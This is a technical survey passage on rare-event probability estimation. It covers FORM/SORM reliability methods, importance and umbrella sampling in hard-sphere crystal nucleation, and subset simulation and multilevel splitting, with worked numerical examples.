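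One response is for the profession to standardise the type of distribution used for each kind of load and material, so that two engineers who assess the same structure get the same answer. They can then compare designs with each other and with a common target. But an agreed distribution may still have the wrong tail, so the calculated failure probability is partly a convention and may not match the frequency of actual collapses.

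Another response is to carry the uncertainty through to the answer. Methods based on imprecise probabilities use a set of plausible distributions for each input and report a range of failure probabilities. In the example, if we know only that the load is either normal or Gumbel, the range is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁴. Other methods describe the inputs with intervals or fuzzy sets, and *Augmented First Order Reliability Method* (2023) obtains fuzzy failure probabilities from a single FORM analysis.

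Giovanis and Shields (2021), in *Imprecise Subset Simulation*, start from a small set of measurements. They use how well each of several types of distribution fits the data to estimate the probability that it is the best one. Then they draw many candidate distributions, varying both the type and the parameters. Running a separate analysis for each candidate would take too much computation, so they run one subset simulation, a method that reaches a rare failure through a series of more likely intermediate events, and reweight its samples for every candidate. They applied this to the buckling of a plate and to a frame whose base is shaken. They report that when data are scarce, the resulting failure probabilities often range over several orders of magnitude.

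Such a range covers only the candidates considered. If they all have light tails, the range can be narrow and exclude the true probability.

The tail of the load distribution also affects how far the load exceeds the resistance when the structure fails. In the example, the average excess is 5.6 if the load is normal and about 11.7 if it is Gumbel. Broccardo and Royset, in *Beyond the Design Point*, adjusted two load distributions until both gave the same failure probability, 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, to show that equally probable failures can differ in severity. They propose reporting a typical failure point, well inside the failing region, along with the probability.

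### Several design points and strongly curved boundaries

Even with the right input distributions, the geometry can defeat the method. Breitung considers two standard normal inputs and the function

g = β²/2 − u₁u₂.

The structure fails when both inputs are large and positive or both are large and negative, so there are two design points, each at distance β. For β = 4, the exact probability is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. FORM gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ at one design point and 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ when summed over both. The sum is too high because both parts of the boundary bend away from the origin. Since βκ = 1 at each point, the curvature correction divides the sum by √2 and gives 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, within 4% of the exact value.

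Overlooking one of two equally near design points makes the estimate too low by a factor of two at most, but overlooking the nearest point can cause a much larger error. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) includes a test problem in which the structure fails if u₁ exceeds 4 or u₂ exceeds 5. An engineer who found only the second design point would report a failure probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about a hundredth of the true 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake, since the point found is on the failure boundary and is closer to the origin than nearby boundary points.

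Breitung's *Is it time to adjust the sails?* describes how engineers guard against this by restarting the search from many random points. Chiron describes a more systematic method by Der Kiureghian and Dakessian. After each search, they add a bulge to g around the design point just found, so that its neighbourhood counts as safe, and search again. They stop when the search returns a point created by a bulge. The regions around different design points can overlap, so adding their probabilities may count some failures twice. Engineers often compute upper and lower bounds on the total instead.

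Neither method is guaranteed to find every point, and a search can also fail outright. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) applied FORM to the Ishigami function, a strongly oscillating test function of three variables with six separate failing regions. After 50 evaluations, the search ended at a point that the paper calls aberrant, and FORM gave a failure probability of 0.54.

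Some boundaries have no separate design points. If failure means lying outside a circle of radius 4, every point on the circle is equally near. With two inputs, the exact probability is exp(−8), or 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the FORM estimate. With ten inputs and a sphere of the same radius, the exact probability is 10%, but FORM still gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The curvature correction doesn't help, because κ = −1/β in every direction on the sphere, which makes each factor 1/√(1 + βκ) infinite. *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) warns of such singularities in second-order formulas.

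### Many inputs

An earthquake record may be represented by a thousand or more random inputs. The squares of n standard normal inputs add up to about n, so nearly every draw lies at a distance close to √n from the origin. For n = 1,000, that distance is 31.6, plus or minus about 0.7, while the design point may be at a distance of 4. Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, called this thin shell the important ring. The design point has the highest probability density of any failure point, but the region near it has so little volume that nearly all the failure probability lies in the shell.

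This alone does not make FORM wrong. If the boundary is a plane, Φ(−β) is exact for any number of inputs, because only the input in the direction of the design point matters. But the plane now has to match the boundary about thirty units away from the point where the engineer examined it.

Even a small curvature can ruin the estimate when there are many inputs. For example, a problem might have 1,000 inputs, a design point at distance 4, and a curvature of 0.005 in each of the other 999 directions. Moving one standard deviation along any one of those directions shifts the boundary by only 0.0025. But in a typical draw, the 999 shifts add up to about 2.5, so the boundary is effectively at distance 6.5 if it bends away from the origin and 1.5 if it bends towards it.

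| Boundary | FORM | SORM | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Bends away | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Bends towards | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.76 | 0.07 |

SORM also fails, because its derivation assumes a small shift δ, and here δ is 2.5. The last case is the dangerous one, because an engineer would report a failure probability of three in 100,000 for a structure that fails 7% of the time. A few hundred direct samples would expose this error.

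Schueller, Pradlwarter and Koutsourelakis (2004) found in *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions* that procedures that work well with few inputs may become impractical with many, although some sampling methods still work. Chiron cites *The role of the design point for calculating failure probabilities* (Valdebenito, Pradlwarter and Schuëller, 2010) for an example of FORM being inaccurate in high dimensions, and adds that the bias can be large whenever g is nonlinear. Beck and Zuev rule out both FORM and SORM for structures under random shaking, because there are many inputs and failure can occur at any moment.

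Schorlepp and Grafke dispute that high dimension is itself the obstacle. They study systems driven by random noise over time, where a finer time step means more inputs. For noise of constant strength, the curvatures at the design point have a finite sum even in the limit of continuous time, so a few of the largest determine almost all of the correction. In the example above, by contrast, every additional input bends the boundary as much as the last. When the strength of the noise depends on the state of the system, the usual formula no longer scales to ever finer time steps, so they modify it. They demonstrate the result on a substance carried by a random two-dimensional flow. Earlier work had applied the constant-noise version to the three-dimensional equations of fluid motion.

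Whether the method works with many inputs therefore depends on how the boundary's curvature is spread among them, which can't be determined from the number of inputs alone. Schorlepp and Grafke also assume a single design point, and they recommend SORM as a first step rather than a replacement for sampling when the failure region is complicated. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* says that FORM may work well in many high-dimensional engineering problems but provides no way to tell how accurate its answer is. Chiron considers this the main weakness of both FORM and SORM.

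To measure the error, an engineer has to run the real g on samples. A natural choice is importance sampling from a normal distribution centred on the design point, so that about half the draws fail if the boundary is nearly flat. Au and Beck found in *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions* (2002) that this works with many inputs only if the sampling distribution has nearly the same spread as the original one in every direction. If the spread is 10% too wide in each of a thousand inputs, the average squared weight grows by a factor of about four million, and a few draws with enormous weights dominate the estimate. Matching the spread doesn't help if the design point is misleading. According to *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022), Katafygiotis and Zuev concluded that choosing a suitable sampling distribution is practically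 impossible for strongly nonlinear problems.

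## Importance sampling along a coarse variable in statistical mechanics

A liquid about to freeze has no useful design point. Its state is the positions of thousands of molecules, and a crystal can start anywhere in it, in any orientation and by a huge number of routes. Physicists who simulate freezing therefore choose a single number that rises as the liquid crystallises, such as the size of the largest crystalline cluster. They bias the simulation towards high values of this number and use importance sampling to correct for the bias.

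### The importance sampling identity

Let f be the true density of X and A the rare event, and let 1_A(x) be 1 if x is in A and 0 otherwise. The tail probability is the integral of 1_A(x) f(x). Multiplying and dividing by another density q gives

p = ∫ 1_A(x) [f(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx = E_q[1_A(X) w(X)], where w(x) = f(x)/q(x).

Here E_q is the expected value when we draw X from q. The average over N independent draws has variance

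(E_q[1_A w²] − p²)/N.

One of the two factors of w turns the expected value under q into one under f, so E_q[1_A w²] = E_f[1_A w]. This is p times the average weight of a failure drawn from f. A good q therefore gives small weights to the failures that are most likely under f.

The estimator's variance is zero when q is the true distribution restricted to the event A, but the formula for this q, q*(x) = 1_A(x) f(x)/p, contains the unknown p. Guyader and Touchette (2021) point out in *Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling* that it is also hard to restrict a simulation to A.

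Importance sampling can make an event common and still estimate its probability inefficiently. Suppose X is standard normal and the event is X > 4, which has probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Direct sampling would need about three million draws for a relative error of 10%. If we instead draw from q, a normal distribution with the same variance centred at 4, half the draws exceed 4, and about 450 draws are enough. If we centre q at 8, nearly every draw exceeds 4, but we need 1.1 million draws, because the most likely values of X above 4 are just above 4, where q now rarely draws and the weights are large.

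### Tilting by a coarse variable

Nobody can guess a good density for the positions of ten thousand particles, but we can build one from f. Let h(x) be a coarse variable and B a positive function that grows with h, and take

q(x) = f(x) B(h(x))/Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Exponential tilting, which large deviations theory uses in its proofs, is the case B = exp(kh). The weight of a sample is then Z/B(h(x)), which depends on the coarse variable and nothing else.

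Because q has exactly the same proportions as f among states with the same value of h, it avoids the problem that Au and Beck found with many inputs, where a slight mismatch of spread in each of a thousand directions produced enormous weights. The analyst only has to choose a function of one number. Guyader and Touchette show that q can also be efficient when the weights vary among samples with the same h, provided the variation stays within certain bounds.

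If h alone determines whether the event occurs, a suitable B brings q close to the ideal distribution. Otherwise, the estimate is still unbiased, but events at low values of h have large weights and can dominate the variance.

The remaining problems are drawing samples from q and finding Z. Markov chain Monte Carlo solves the first. The program starts from some state and proposes a small random change, such as moving one particle slightly. It accepts the change with probability min(1, q(new)/q(old)) and otherwise keeps the old state. Over a long run, it visits states in proportion to q. Z cancels in the ratio, so the program can produce samples without knowing it.

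### Umbrella sampling

Torrie and Valleau developed umbrella sampling in the 1970s to carry out this plan for molecular systems. *Crystal nucleation of hard spheres using molecular dynamics, umbrella sampling* (Filion, Hermes and colleagues, 2010) describes how the method works for a liquid of hard spheres, which cannot overlap but otherwise do not interact.

The physicist first defines the coarse variable n as the number of spheres in the largest connected group of solid spheres. For each sphere, the program computes a list of numbers that describes the directions of its neighbours. Two neighbouring spheres share a crystal-like bond if their lists are similar enough, and a sphere counts as solid if it has at least a set number of these bonds, often between six and eight.

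Small crystalline clusters form and melt all the time, but an unbiased run would almost never contain a large one. The physicist therefore adds an artificial energy

U(n) = (λ/2)(n − n₀)²,

which acts like a spring and holds the cluster near a target size n₀. A series of runs, called windows, uses successively larger targets. De Jager, Castagnède and colleagues (2025), in *Local composition fluctuations act as precursors for crystal nucleation*, moved the target up by 10 spheres at a time. Each window held 10,000 spheres and ran for a million cycles, of which the first 400,000 only served to let the system settle.

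The aim is to find P(n), the probability that the largest cluster has size n in the unbiased liquid. The free energy along n is

F(n) = −kT ln P(n),

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A rise of one kT makes a size e ≈ 2.7 times less likely. F is to cluster size roughly what a rate function is to an average, and it accounts for all the arrangements that share a given n.

### Joining the windows

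In window i, the program samples sizes in proportion to P(n) exp(−Uᵢ(n)), with Uᵢ in units of kT. Multiplying the histogram of these sizes by exp(Uᵢ(n)) gives P(n) in that range up to an unknown constant factor. Where the samples from two neighbouring windows include the same sizes, the two estimates of P(n) must agree, which fixes the ratio of their constants.

The weighted histogram analysis method (WHAM) does this for all windows at once. If window i supplied Nᵢ samples, of which Hᵢ(n) had size n, WHAM solves the pair of equations

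P(n) = Σᵢ Hᵢ(n) / Σᵢ Nᵢ exp(gᵢ − Uᵢ(n)),

exp(−gᵢ) = Σₙ P(n) exp(−Uᵢ(n)).

The program guesses the constants gᵢ, computes P(n) from the first equation, computes better constants from the second, and repeats until they stop changing.

The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), which Shirts and Chodera published in 2008, needs no histogram. It gives each sample x a weight of 1/Σᵢ Nᵢ exp(gᵢ − Uᵢ(x)) and finds the constants gᵢ from the same kind of condition, with a sum over samples instead of over n. The denominator is proportional to q(x)/f(x), where q is the mixture of all the windows' distributions, so MBAR is importance sampling from that mixture, with the unknown constants estimated from the same samples.

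Suppose a barrier is 27.5 kT high and its top is at a cluster size of 112 spheres. A cluster of that size is then about 10¹² times less likely than the ordinary liquid. If the windows are ten spheres apart, eleven steps cover the range, and the probability falls by a factor of only about 12 per step on average.

If neighbouring windows share no sizes, the data do not determine the constants. With the spring that de Jager and colleagues used, a run where the free energy is flat would spend only about 0.2% of its time at or beyond the midpoint to the next window. That overlap can be enough, but only if the runs are long.

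### The committor

Cluster size is a guess at a good coordinate. The ideal coordinate is the committor c(x), the probability that a trajectory starting from state x reaches the crystal before it returns to the liquid. It is 0 in the liquid, 1 in the crystal, and ½ for states that are equally likely to reach either one first. Once c(x) is known, no other property of x helps predict which state the system will reach first.

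The committor also gives the ideal sampling distribution for trajectories. Suppose the system moves from x to y with probability P(x, y). Then c(x) is the sum of P(x, y) c(y) over all y, so the modified probabilities P(x, y) c(y)/c(x) add up to 1. If the system moves with these probabilities instead, every trajectory reaches the crystal. A trajectory's weight is the product of c(x)/c(y) over its steps, which simplifies to c(start)/c(end). Since c is 1 in the crystal, every trajectory has weight c(start), which is the tail probability. As with q*, building this sampler requires already knowing the probability we want to estimate.

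One can try to learn an approximation instead. Ferré and Touchette (2019), in *Adaptive sampling of large deviations*, estimate a near-ideal modified process from a single trajectory and adjust the force on the system as the estimate improves. They tested the algorithm on simple systems as a proof of concept.

Physicists can estimate the committor of a single state by launching perhaps a hundred short trajectories from it with different random velocities and counting how many crystallise. They can use these estimates to test any proposed coordinate. If cluster size were a perfect coordinate, all clusters of the critical size would have committors close to ½. If some nearly always grow and others nearly always melt, some other property also affects the outcome. According to *Brute-force nucleation rates of hard spheres compared with rare-event methods* (Gispen and Dijkstra, 2023), such tests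 show that cluster size is an imperfect coordinate and that the degree of order inside the cluster also matters.

### Transition path sampling

Transition path sampling avoids having to choose a coordinate by modifying whole trajectories. It starts from an initial trajectory, possibly artificial, that leads from liquid to crystal. The program picks a random moment on it, changes the velocities slightly, and runs the system forwards and backwards in time from there. If the new trajectory still connects liquid to crystal, it replaces the old one with a probability chosen so that trajectories appear in their true proportions. Otherwise the program keeps the old one and tries again.

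The physicist needs a way to recognise the liquid and the crystal, but doesn't need a measure of progress between them. Ferré and Touchette class the method as a form of importance sampling. It samples from the ideal distribution, which is the true distribution restricted to trajectories that crystallise. This is possible because Markov chain Monte Carlo doesn't need the normalising constant. But that constant is the tail probability, so the trajectories alone show how the event happens, not how often. To get the rate, physicists add another calculation, such as sampling in a series of windows that move the end of the trajectory gradually from liquid to crystal. Researchers have since adapted the idea to text generated by language models.

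A chain of small edits can also stay among trajectories similar to the first one, so the program may never find a very different route if one exists.

### Crystal nucleation in hard spheres

Nucleation, the formation of a crystal large enough to keep growing, has been the main test of these methods. A small cluster costs free energy because of its surface and gains free energy because of its volume. Classical nucleation theory puts the total for a cluster of radius R at

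ΔG(R) = 4πγR² − (4/3)π ρ|Δμ| R³,

where γ is the surface tension between crystal and liquid, ρ the density of the crystal, and |Δμ| the free energy gained per particle by crystallising. This rises to a maximum of 16πγ³/(3ρ²|Δμ|²) at the critical radius 2γ/(ρ|Δμ|). Smaller clusters tend to melt and larger ones tend to grow.

The nucleation rate per unit volume is a kinetic factor times exp(−ΔG*/kT), where ΔG* is the height of the barrier. Experimenters knew neither quantity in advance, so they usually adjusted the theory's free parameters to fit their measurements. Auer and Frenkel (2001), in *Prediction of absolute crystal-nucleation rate in hard-sphere colloids*, computed both by simulation. They obtained the barrier from umbrella sampling and the kinetic factor from ordinary simulations started at the top of the barrier, so their prediction used no data from nucleation experiments.

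In one case studied by Filion and colleagues, the barrier is 27.5 kT and the critical cluster has 112 spheres. The rate is the product of a kinetic factor of about 7, in their units, and an exponential factor of about 10⁻¹², so nearly all the rarity comes from the barrier. An error of one kT in the barrier's height changes the rate by a factor of 2.7.

They also changed the definition of the coarse variable. When they required ten crystal-like bonds for a solid sphere instead of six, the critical cluster shrank from 102 spheres to 30, because fewer spheres near the surface counted as solid. The barrier only changed from 19.6 kT to 19.4, which is within the error, so the estimate didn't depend on exactly how they distinguished crystal from liquid. But size doesn't capture everything about a cluster. Clusters of similar size gained particles at rates that differed more than tenfold, and those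 with smoother surfaces gained them more slowly.

Umbrella sampling was more accurate here than the classical theory would have been with independently determined constants. Other researchers had calculated the surface tension of a flat boundary between crystal and liquid as about 0.56 in the usual units. With this value, the classical formula gives a barrier of about 8 kT in the case where umbrella sampling gave 19.6 kT, and hence a rate about a hundred thousand times too high.

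### Testing the simulations against each other

The rates that Auer and Frenkel predicted disagreed with experiments on colloids, which are suspensions of tiny plastic spheres in a liquid. When the volume fraction (the share of space that the spheres fill) was low, crystals appeared up to ten billion times faster in the laboratory than in the simulations. At high volume fractions, where nucleation is quick, the predicted and measured rates roughly agreed.

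Umbrella sampling itself may have caused the gap, since a poor coarse variable can give a wrong rate and the gap was largest where rates could be computed only with rare-event methods. Filion and colleagues compared umbrella sampling with direct simulation and with forward flux sampling, a splitting method that multiplies the probabilities of successive steps in a cluster's growth. All three gave consistent rates. Richard and Speck (2018), in *Crystallization of hard spheres revisited. II*, found that forward flux sampling and two methods based on simulated crystalline droplets agreed wherever their ranges overlapped.

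Gispen and Dijkstra then extended the direct simulations. They ran systems of 20,000 nearly hard spheres until some crystallised, and calculated the nucleation rate by dividing the number of crystallisations by the total volume and time simulated. At their lowest volume fraction, 0.528, where the barrier is about 28 kT, they saw only three crystallisations, but this was enough to estimate the rate's order of magnitude. The result agreed with the umbrella sampling rates of Filion and colleagues and with seeding, in which researchers insert a ready-made crystal into the liquid and use its behaviour to set the constants in the classical formula.

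This is strong evidence for barriers up to 28 kT. Direct simulation can't reach the higher barriers at lower volume fractions. Near a volume fraction of 0.521, umbrella sampling and forward flux sampling differ by about three orders of magnitude, which is a large error for a probability estimate but far smaller than the gap between simulation and experiment.

### What the experiments measured

If the simulations correctly solve the hard-sphere model, either real colloids differ from the model or the experimenters misread what they saw. In *Hard sphere crystal nucleation rates*, Wöhler and Schilling (2022) list previously proposed explanations, including variation in the spheres' size, electric charge, flow of the surrounding liquid, and sedimentation. They conclude that none of these explains the gap between the measured and simulated rates, in particular because the two differ greatly in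 how steeply they change with volume fraction.

Wöhler and Schilling's own explanation is that the experimenters overcounted nucleation events. In many of the experiments, researchers estimated the number of crystals by dividing the total crystalline volume by the volume of an average crystal, whose size they inferred from the width of a peak in the scattered light. But that width may instead reflect the size of a domain, a region of uniform orientation inside a larger crystal. In Wöhler and Schilling's simulations, nearly every crystal consisted of several domains, because new ones kept forming on its surface as it grew. Researchers using the scattering method would have counted each domain as a separate nucleation event.

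In their model, the rate at which these extra domains form varies as the fourth root of the true nucleation rate. When the nucleation rate falls by a factor of 10¹², the apparent rate falls by only about a thousand, which would account for the difference in slope. With this correction, the simulations match the measurements. However, the researchers estimated how often domains form by inspecting snapshots, and their simulated systems were too small for the small-angle scattering experiments, so they had to argue indirectly there.

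*Heterogeneous versus homogeneous crystal nucleation in hard spheres* (2021) offers another explanation, that crystals start on the walls of the container. The paper combines the rates for the walls and for the interior of the liquid, and argues that correcting for the walls could remove much of the gap.

The volume fraction is also hard to measure. *Crystal Nucleation in Liquids* (2016) gives a typical error of ±0.004 and says this changes the rate by about a factor of ten. Later simulations by Wöhler and Schilling suggest a change of more than a hundredfold, since their rates rise 36-fold between volume fractions of 0.531 and 0.534.

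Zia (2026), in *Reply to Smallenburg*, estimates that the wait for crystallisation grows about sixfold for every 0.001 drop in volume fraction. The dispute is over whether simulated hard spheres readily separate into crystal and liquid without help. Smallenburg had simulated them at a volume fraction of 0.5325, where 19 of 100 runs crystallised. Zia answers that this is close to the most favourable case. Extrapolating from rates that Auer and Frenkel published in 2004, she calculates that the wait for two million colloidal spheres would be about three hours at 0.53 and 16,000 years at 0.52. Her extrapolation fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate. In classical theory, the barrier rises ever more steeply towards the freezing point, so waits at still lower volume fractions may be longer than she calculates.

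Since the rate changes sixfold for every 0.001 in volume fraction, an error of about 0.013 would explain a gap of ten orders of magnitude. That is three times the typical error given in the 2016 review, but Kürten, Castagnède and colleagues (2025), in *The Free-Energy Barrier of Precritical Nuclei in Hard Spheres*, suspect that the error in the older experiments was larger. They tracked individual spheres under a microscope and matched the sample's volume fraction to the simulations by the arrangement of neighbouring particles, with an estimated error below 0.0025. Critical clusters were too rare to wait for, so they counted the smaller ones that form and melt all the time. At volume fractions of 0.495, 0.505 and 0.520, where most of the gap lies, the free energies of these clusters agreed with simulation. At 0.530 and 0.540 they differed by about one kT.

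This is the most direct comparison so far, but it covers only small clusters, and Kürten and colleagues acknowledge that a small difference could grow for larger ones. In December 2025 de Jager and colleagues still described the discrepancy as persistent. Its cause remains unsettled, though most of the evidence now points to the experiments or their interpretation rather than to the sampling.

### Hidden slow variables

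Umbrella sampling assumes that all other variables have time to settle while the spring holds n in place. A slow variable that is not part of the bias breaks this assumption.

Suppose clusters come in two forms, A and B, which convert into each other far more slowly than any run lasts. Small clusters are nearly always A. At the critical size, forming a cluster takes 30 kT of free energy in form A but only 20 kT in form B, so nearly all real nucleation goes through B. A physicist starts from the liquid and begins each window from the last state of the one before. Every window then contains only A, and the joined curve gives a barrier of 30 kT. The estimated rate is therefore too low by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. The curve is smooth, the windows overlap, and the calculated error is small, because WHAM and MBAR assume each run sampled its window fairly.

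The usual check is to go through the windows in the opposite direction. If the physicist starts from a large B crystal and shrinks it, the free energy curve will be different, a dependence on direction called hysteresis. Independent runs from different starting states may also give different results, or neighbouring windows may overlap poorly because the system jumped from one form to the other between them. But these checks work only if some run reaches B, because runs that all begin in the liquid and stay in A will give the same wrong answer.

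A physicist who has identified the slow variable can add a second bias along it. Letting neighbouring windows exchange states can also help, as can using moves that no real system could make. De Jager and colleagues used such moves for spheres of unequal size, where crystals tend to contain larger and more uniform spheres. Their program could swap two distant spheres, so a cluster's composition settled quickly.

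The settled composition may then be unrealistic, because a cluster in direct simulations grows too fast to exchange its spheres. De Jager and colleagues found somewhat higher rates with umbrella sampling than with direct simulations. They suggest that real clusters have no time to reach their best composition, so their growth follows a path with a slightly higher barrier. They are cautious about this explanation because the umbrella results were noisy. It is also less convincing because critical clusters from the two methods had similar compositions.

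### A missed failure region

Ordinary importance sampling can go wrong in the same way even without slow dynamics. Let X be standard normal, and suppose a system fails if X is above 4 or below −3.5. The two regions have probabilities of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, so the failure probability p is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴.

An analyst who knows only about the upper region draws 10,000 values from a normal distribution centred at 4. Each value has a 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of falling below −3.5, so the estimate will almost certainly be near 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about an eighth of the true value, with an apparent relative error of 2%.

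The estimate is unbiased only because some almost impossible draws have very large weights. A draw at −3.5, for example, would have a weight of e²², or 3.6 billion, and would push the estimated probability to about 360,000. Such draws make the true variance per draw more than ten billion times that of direct sampling.

| Sampling distribution | Usual estimate from 10,000 draws | Apparent relative error | True relative error |
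|---|---|---|---|
| Centred at 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2% | 9 million % |
| Centred at −3.5 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2% | 1 million % |
| Half of the draws from each | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| True distribution (direct sampling) | 0 to 6 × 10⁻⁴ | varies | 62% |

The analyst could check whether the weights of all the draws, including those that don't fail, average to 1, as they should in the long run. Here the average would usually be well below 1, which shows that the draws have missed much of the true distribution. But the average would be just as low if the lower region did not exist, so the analyst could not tell from it whether the unexplored part contains failures. In this case, a direct sample of 100,000 would reveal the lower region, because about 23 of its roughly 26 failures would fall there. Direct sampling would not help if the failure probability were 10⁻⁹.

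Guyader and Touchette analyse a related case, in which the average of n standard normal variables must be above 1 or below −b, with b greater than 1. The example above is this case with n = 16 and the lower threshold moved to −0.875. They tilt the distribution towards 1, the likelier side, and ask how the required number of draws grows with n. The method is efficient only if b is at least 3. Working through the exponents shows that it does worse than direct sampling when b is below about 2.7.

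The overlooked region is the rarer one in their example, so a typical run gives nearly the right answer despite the enormous variance. The same is true in the table when the analyst centres q at −3.5, and the estimate is usually only 12% too low. But in the first row, the overlooked region contains most of the probability, and a typical run is wrong by a factor of eight. An analyst who sees only the draws cannot tell which case applies.

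Glasserman and Wang gave counterexamples for such cases. Guyader and Touchette report that in these counterexamples, exponential tilting can perform worse than direct sampling, and the second moment of the estimate can even grow faster than any exponential in n. So when a rare event consists of separate regions, making it typical does not guarantee a good estimate.

Drawing from a mixture with one component for each region fixes this. If half the draws are centred at 4 and half at −3.5, and each weight is calculated from the density of the whole mixture, every failure that is at all likely has a small weight. The relative error is then 2.6%, and this time the apparent error is correct.

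Building this mixture requires knowing about both regions. An analyst who suspects there are others can also take a tenth of the draws from the true distribution, which keeps every weight at or below 10 and the variance at most about ten times that of direct sampling. But those draws will seldom land in a region the analyst has missed. If 1,000 of the 10,000 draws come from the true distribution and the rest from the distribution centred at 4, the chance that the 1,000 include a failure below −3.5 is only about one in five. For a region with a probability of 10⁻⁹, the chance would be one in a million.

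## Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Drawing from a mixture worked in the last example only because the analyst already knew about both failure regions. Splitting, which doesn't require that knowledge, breaks a rare event into a series of fairly likely steps, estimates the probability of each, and multiplies the results. Forward flux sampling, which physicists used to check umbrella sampling, works this way.

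The idea comes from simulations of radiation. In 1951 Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described how to use it to estimate the share of particles that get through a thick shield. Suppose the shield consists of nine layers that each stop nine particles in ten, so one particle in a billion gets through. Whenever a particle gets through one of the first eight layers, the program replaces it with ten copies, each of which counts for a tenth as much and continues independently. If 1,000 particles enter the shield, about 1,000 copies enter each later layer, and about 100 come out at the far side. Each of these counts for 10⁻⁸ of a particle, so the estimated share is 100 × 10⁻⁸/1,000 = 10⁻⁹.

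### Subset simulation

Most systems have no physical layers, but levels of a score can take their place. If b₁ < b₂ < ... < b are increasing levels that end at the failure threshold b, then

P(g ≥ b) = P(g ≥ b₁) × P(g ≥ b₂ given g ≥ b₁) × ...

In 2001 Au and Beck published subset simulation, which chooses the levels as it goes along:

1. Draw N inputs from the true distribution and run the system on each.
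2. Set a level at the score that the top tenth of the samples reach.
3. Discard the samples below the level, and copy the survivors until there are N again.
4. Move the copies at random by Markov chain Monte Carlo, rejecting any move that falls below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until at least a tenth of the samples fail.

The estimate is 0.1 for each level passed, multiplied by the fraction of the final samples that fail.

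In step 4, Au and Beck propose a new value for each input separately and accept it with a probability that depends only on that input's own distribution. They then run the system once on the resulting combination. If its score is below the level, they keep the old sample and count it again. Ordinary Markov chain Monte Carlo would change all the inputs together and accept or reject the change as a whole, so with a thousand inputs it would reject almost every change large enough to be useful. Because the survivors already follow the right distribution, the chains started from them need no time to settle.

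### The cost

With p = 10⁻⁹, nine levels of 0.1, and N = 1,000, the relative error at each level would be √(0.9/(1,000 × 0.1)), or 9.5%, if all the samples were independent. Independent errors combine as the root of the sum of their squares, so the total is √9 × 9.5%, or about 28%. The program needs 1,000 runs at the start and 900 new ones at each of the eight later stages, 8,200 in all. Direct sampling would need about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ runs for the same accuracy.

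The samples are not independent, because each copy starts identical to its parent and diverges only gradually. *Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) gives the usual correction, which multiplies the squared error at each stage by 1 + γ, where γ measures the correlation within the chains. If γ is 3 at every stage after the first, 1,000 samples at each of those stages are only as accurate as 250 independent ones, and the total error rises from 28% to 54%. Getting back to 28% would take about 30,000 runs, still some 400,000 times fewer than direct sampling.

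This correction covers correlation within a level, but errors at different levels can also be correlated, since each population descends from the one before. Breitung gives the formula that includes correlation between levels. If the errors at all nine levels were perfectly correlated, they would add up to 85% even with γ = 0.

The analyst can reduce the correlation by adjusting how far the copies try to move. Long moves often land below the level and are rejected, which leaves repeated samples, while short moves leave the copies close to their parents. The fraction of samples kept at each level matters less. Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011) found in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* that any fraction from 0.1 to 0.3 is about equally efficient.

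### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Frédéric Cérou and Arnaud Guyader published adaptive multilevel splitting in 2007. In a common version, the program discards only the lowest-scoring of N samples at each step, then copies another sample and moves the copy to replace it. Each step multiplies the probability estimate by 1 − 1/N.

If the copies are independent, we can work out the error exactly. For each sample, let s = −ln q, where q is the probability that a fresh draw would score higher. Whatever the score function, s follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and failure begins at s = ln(1/p). The lowest of N such values rises by 1/N per step on average, so the number of steps J before every sample has failed follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p). The estimate (1 − 1/N)ᴶ therefore has an expected value of exactly p and a relative error of about √(ln(1/p)/N).

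For p = 10⁻⁹ and N = 1,000, this gives an error of 14% after about 21,700 runs. Subset simulation with the same number of runs would have an error of 17%, so the finer steps help only a little.

### What is proved about bias

When the analyst fixes the levels in advance and the program picks each copy at random from the survivors, the estimate is exactly right on average. If half as many samples as expected survive a level, the running product is half as large, but each survivor gets twice as many copies. The two effects cancel, and the moves leave the distribution within the level unchanged. This holds even if the copies are dependent or the score is poor.

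In practice, subset simulation chooses its levels from the same samples it counts, which can bias its estimate. According to Kinnear and DiazDelaO, Au and Beck showed that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N. But this analysis treats the levels as fixed and samples from different chains as uncorrelated. Breitung objects that such large-sample arguments don't limit the bias for any particular N, and that the bias could build up from level to level.

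Even when the estimates are unbiased, their distribution can be lopsided. When Breitung ran subset simulation 500 times on a problem with two equally near design points, the logarithms of the estimates nearly followed a bell curve, but the estimates themselves did not. It is therefore better to calculate the margin of error on the logarithm.

### Extreme forces in a turbulent flow

To use splitting, the analyst must be able to draw inputs, run the system on them, and compute a score that rises on the way to failure. The analyst doesn't need a design point, the slopes of the score, or any account of the mechanism. But the score must vary among safe inputs, because if they all score the same, there are no intermediate levels and the method reduces to direct sampling. The ideal score would be the committor, which ranks states by their chance of reaching the event.

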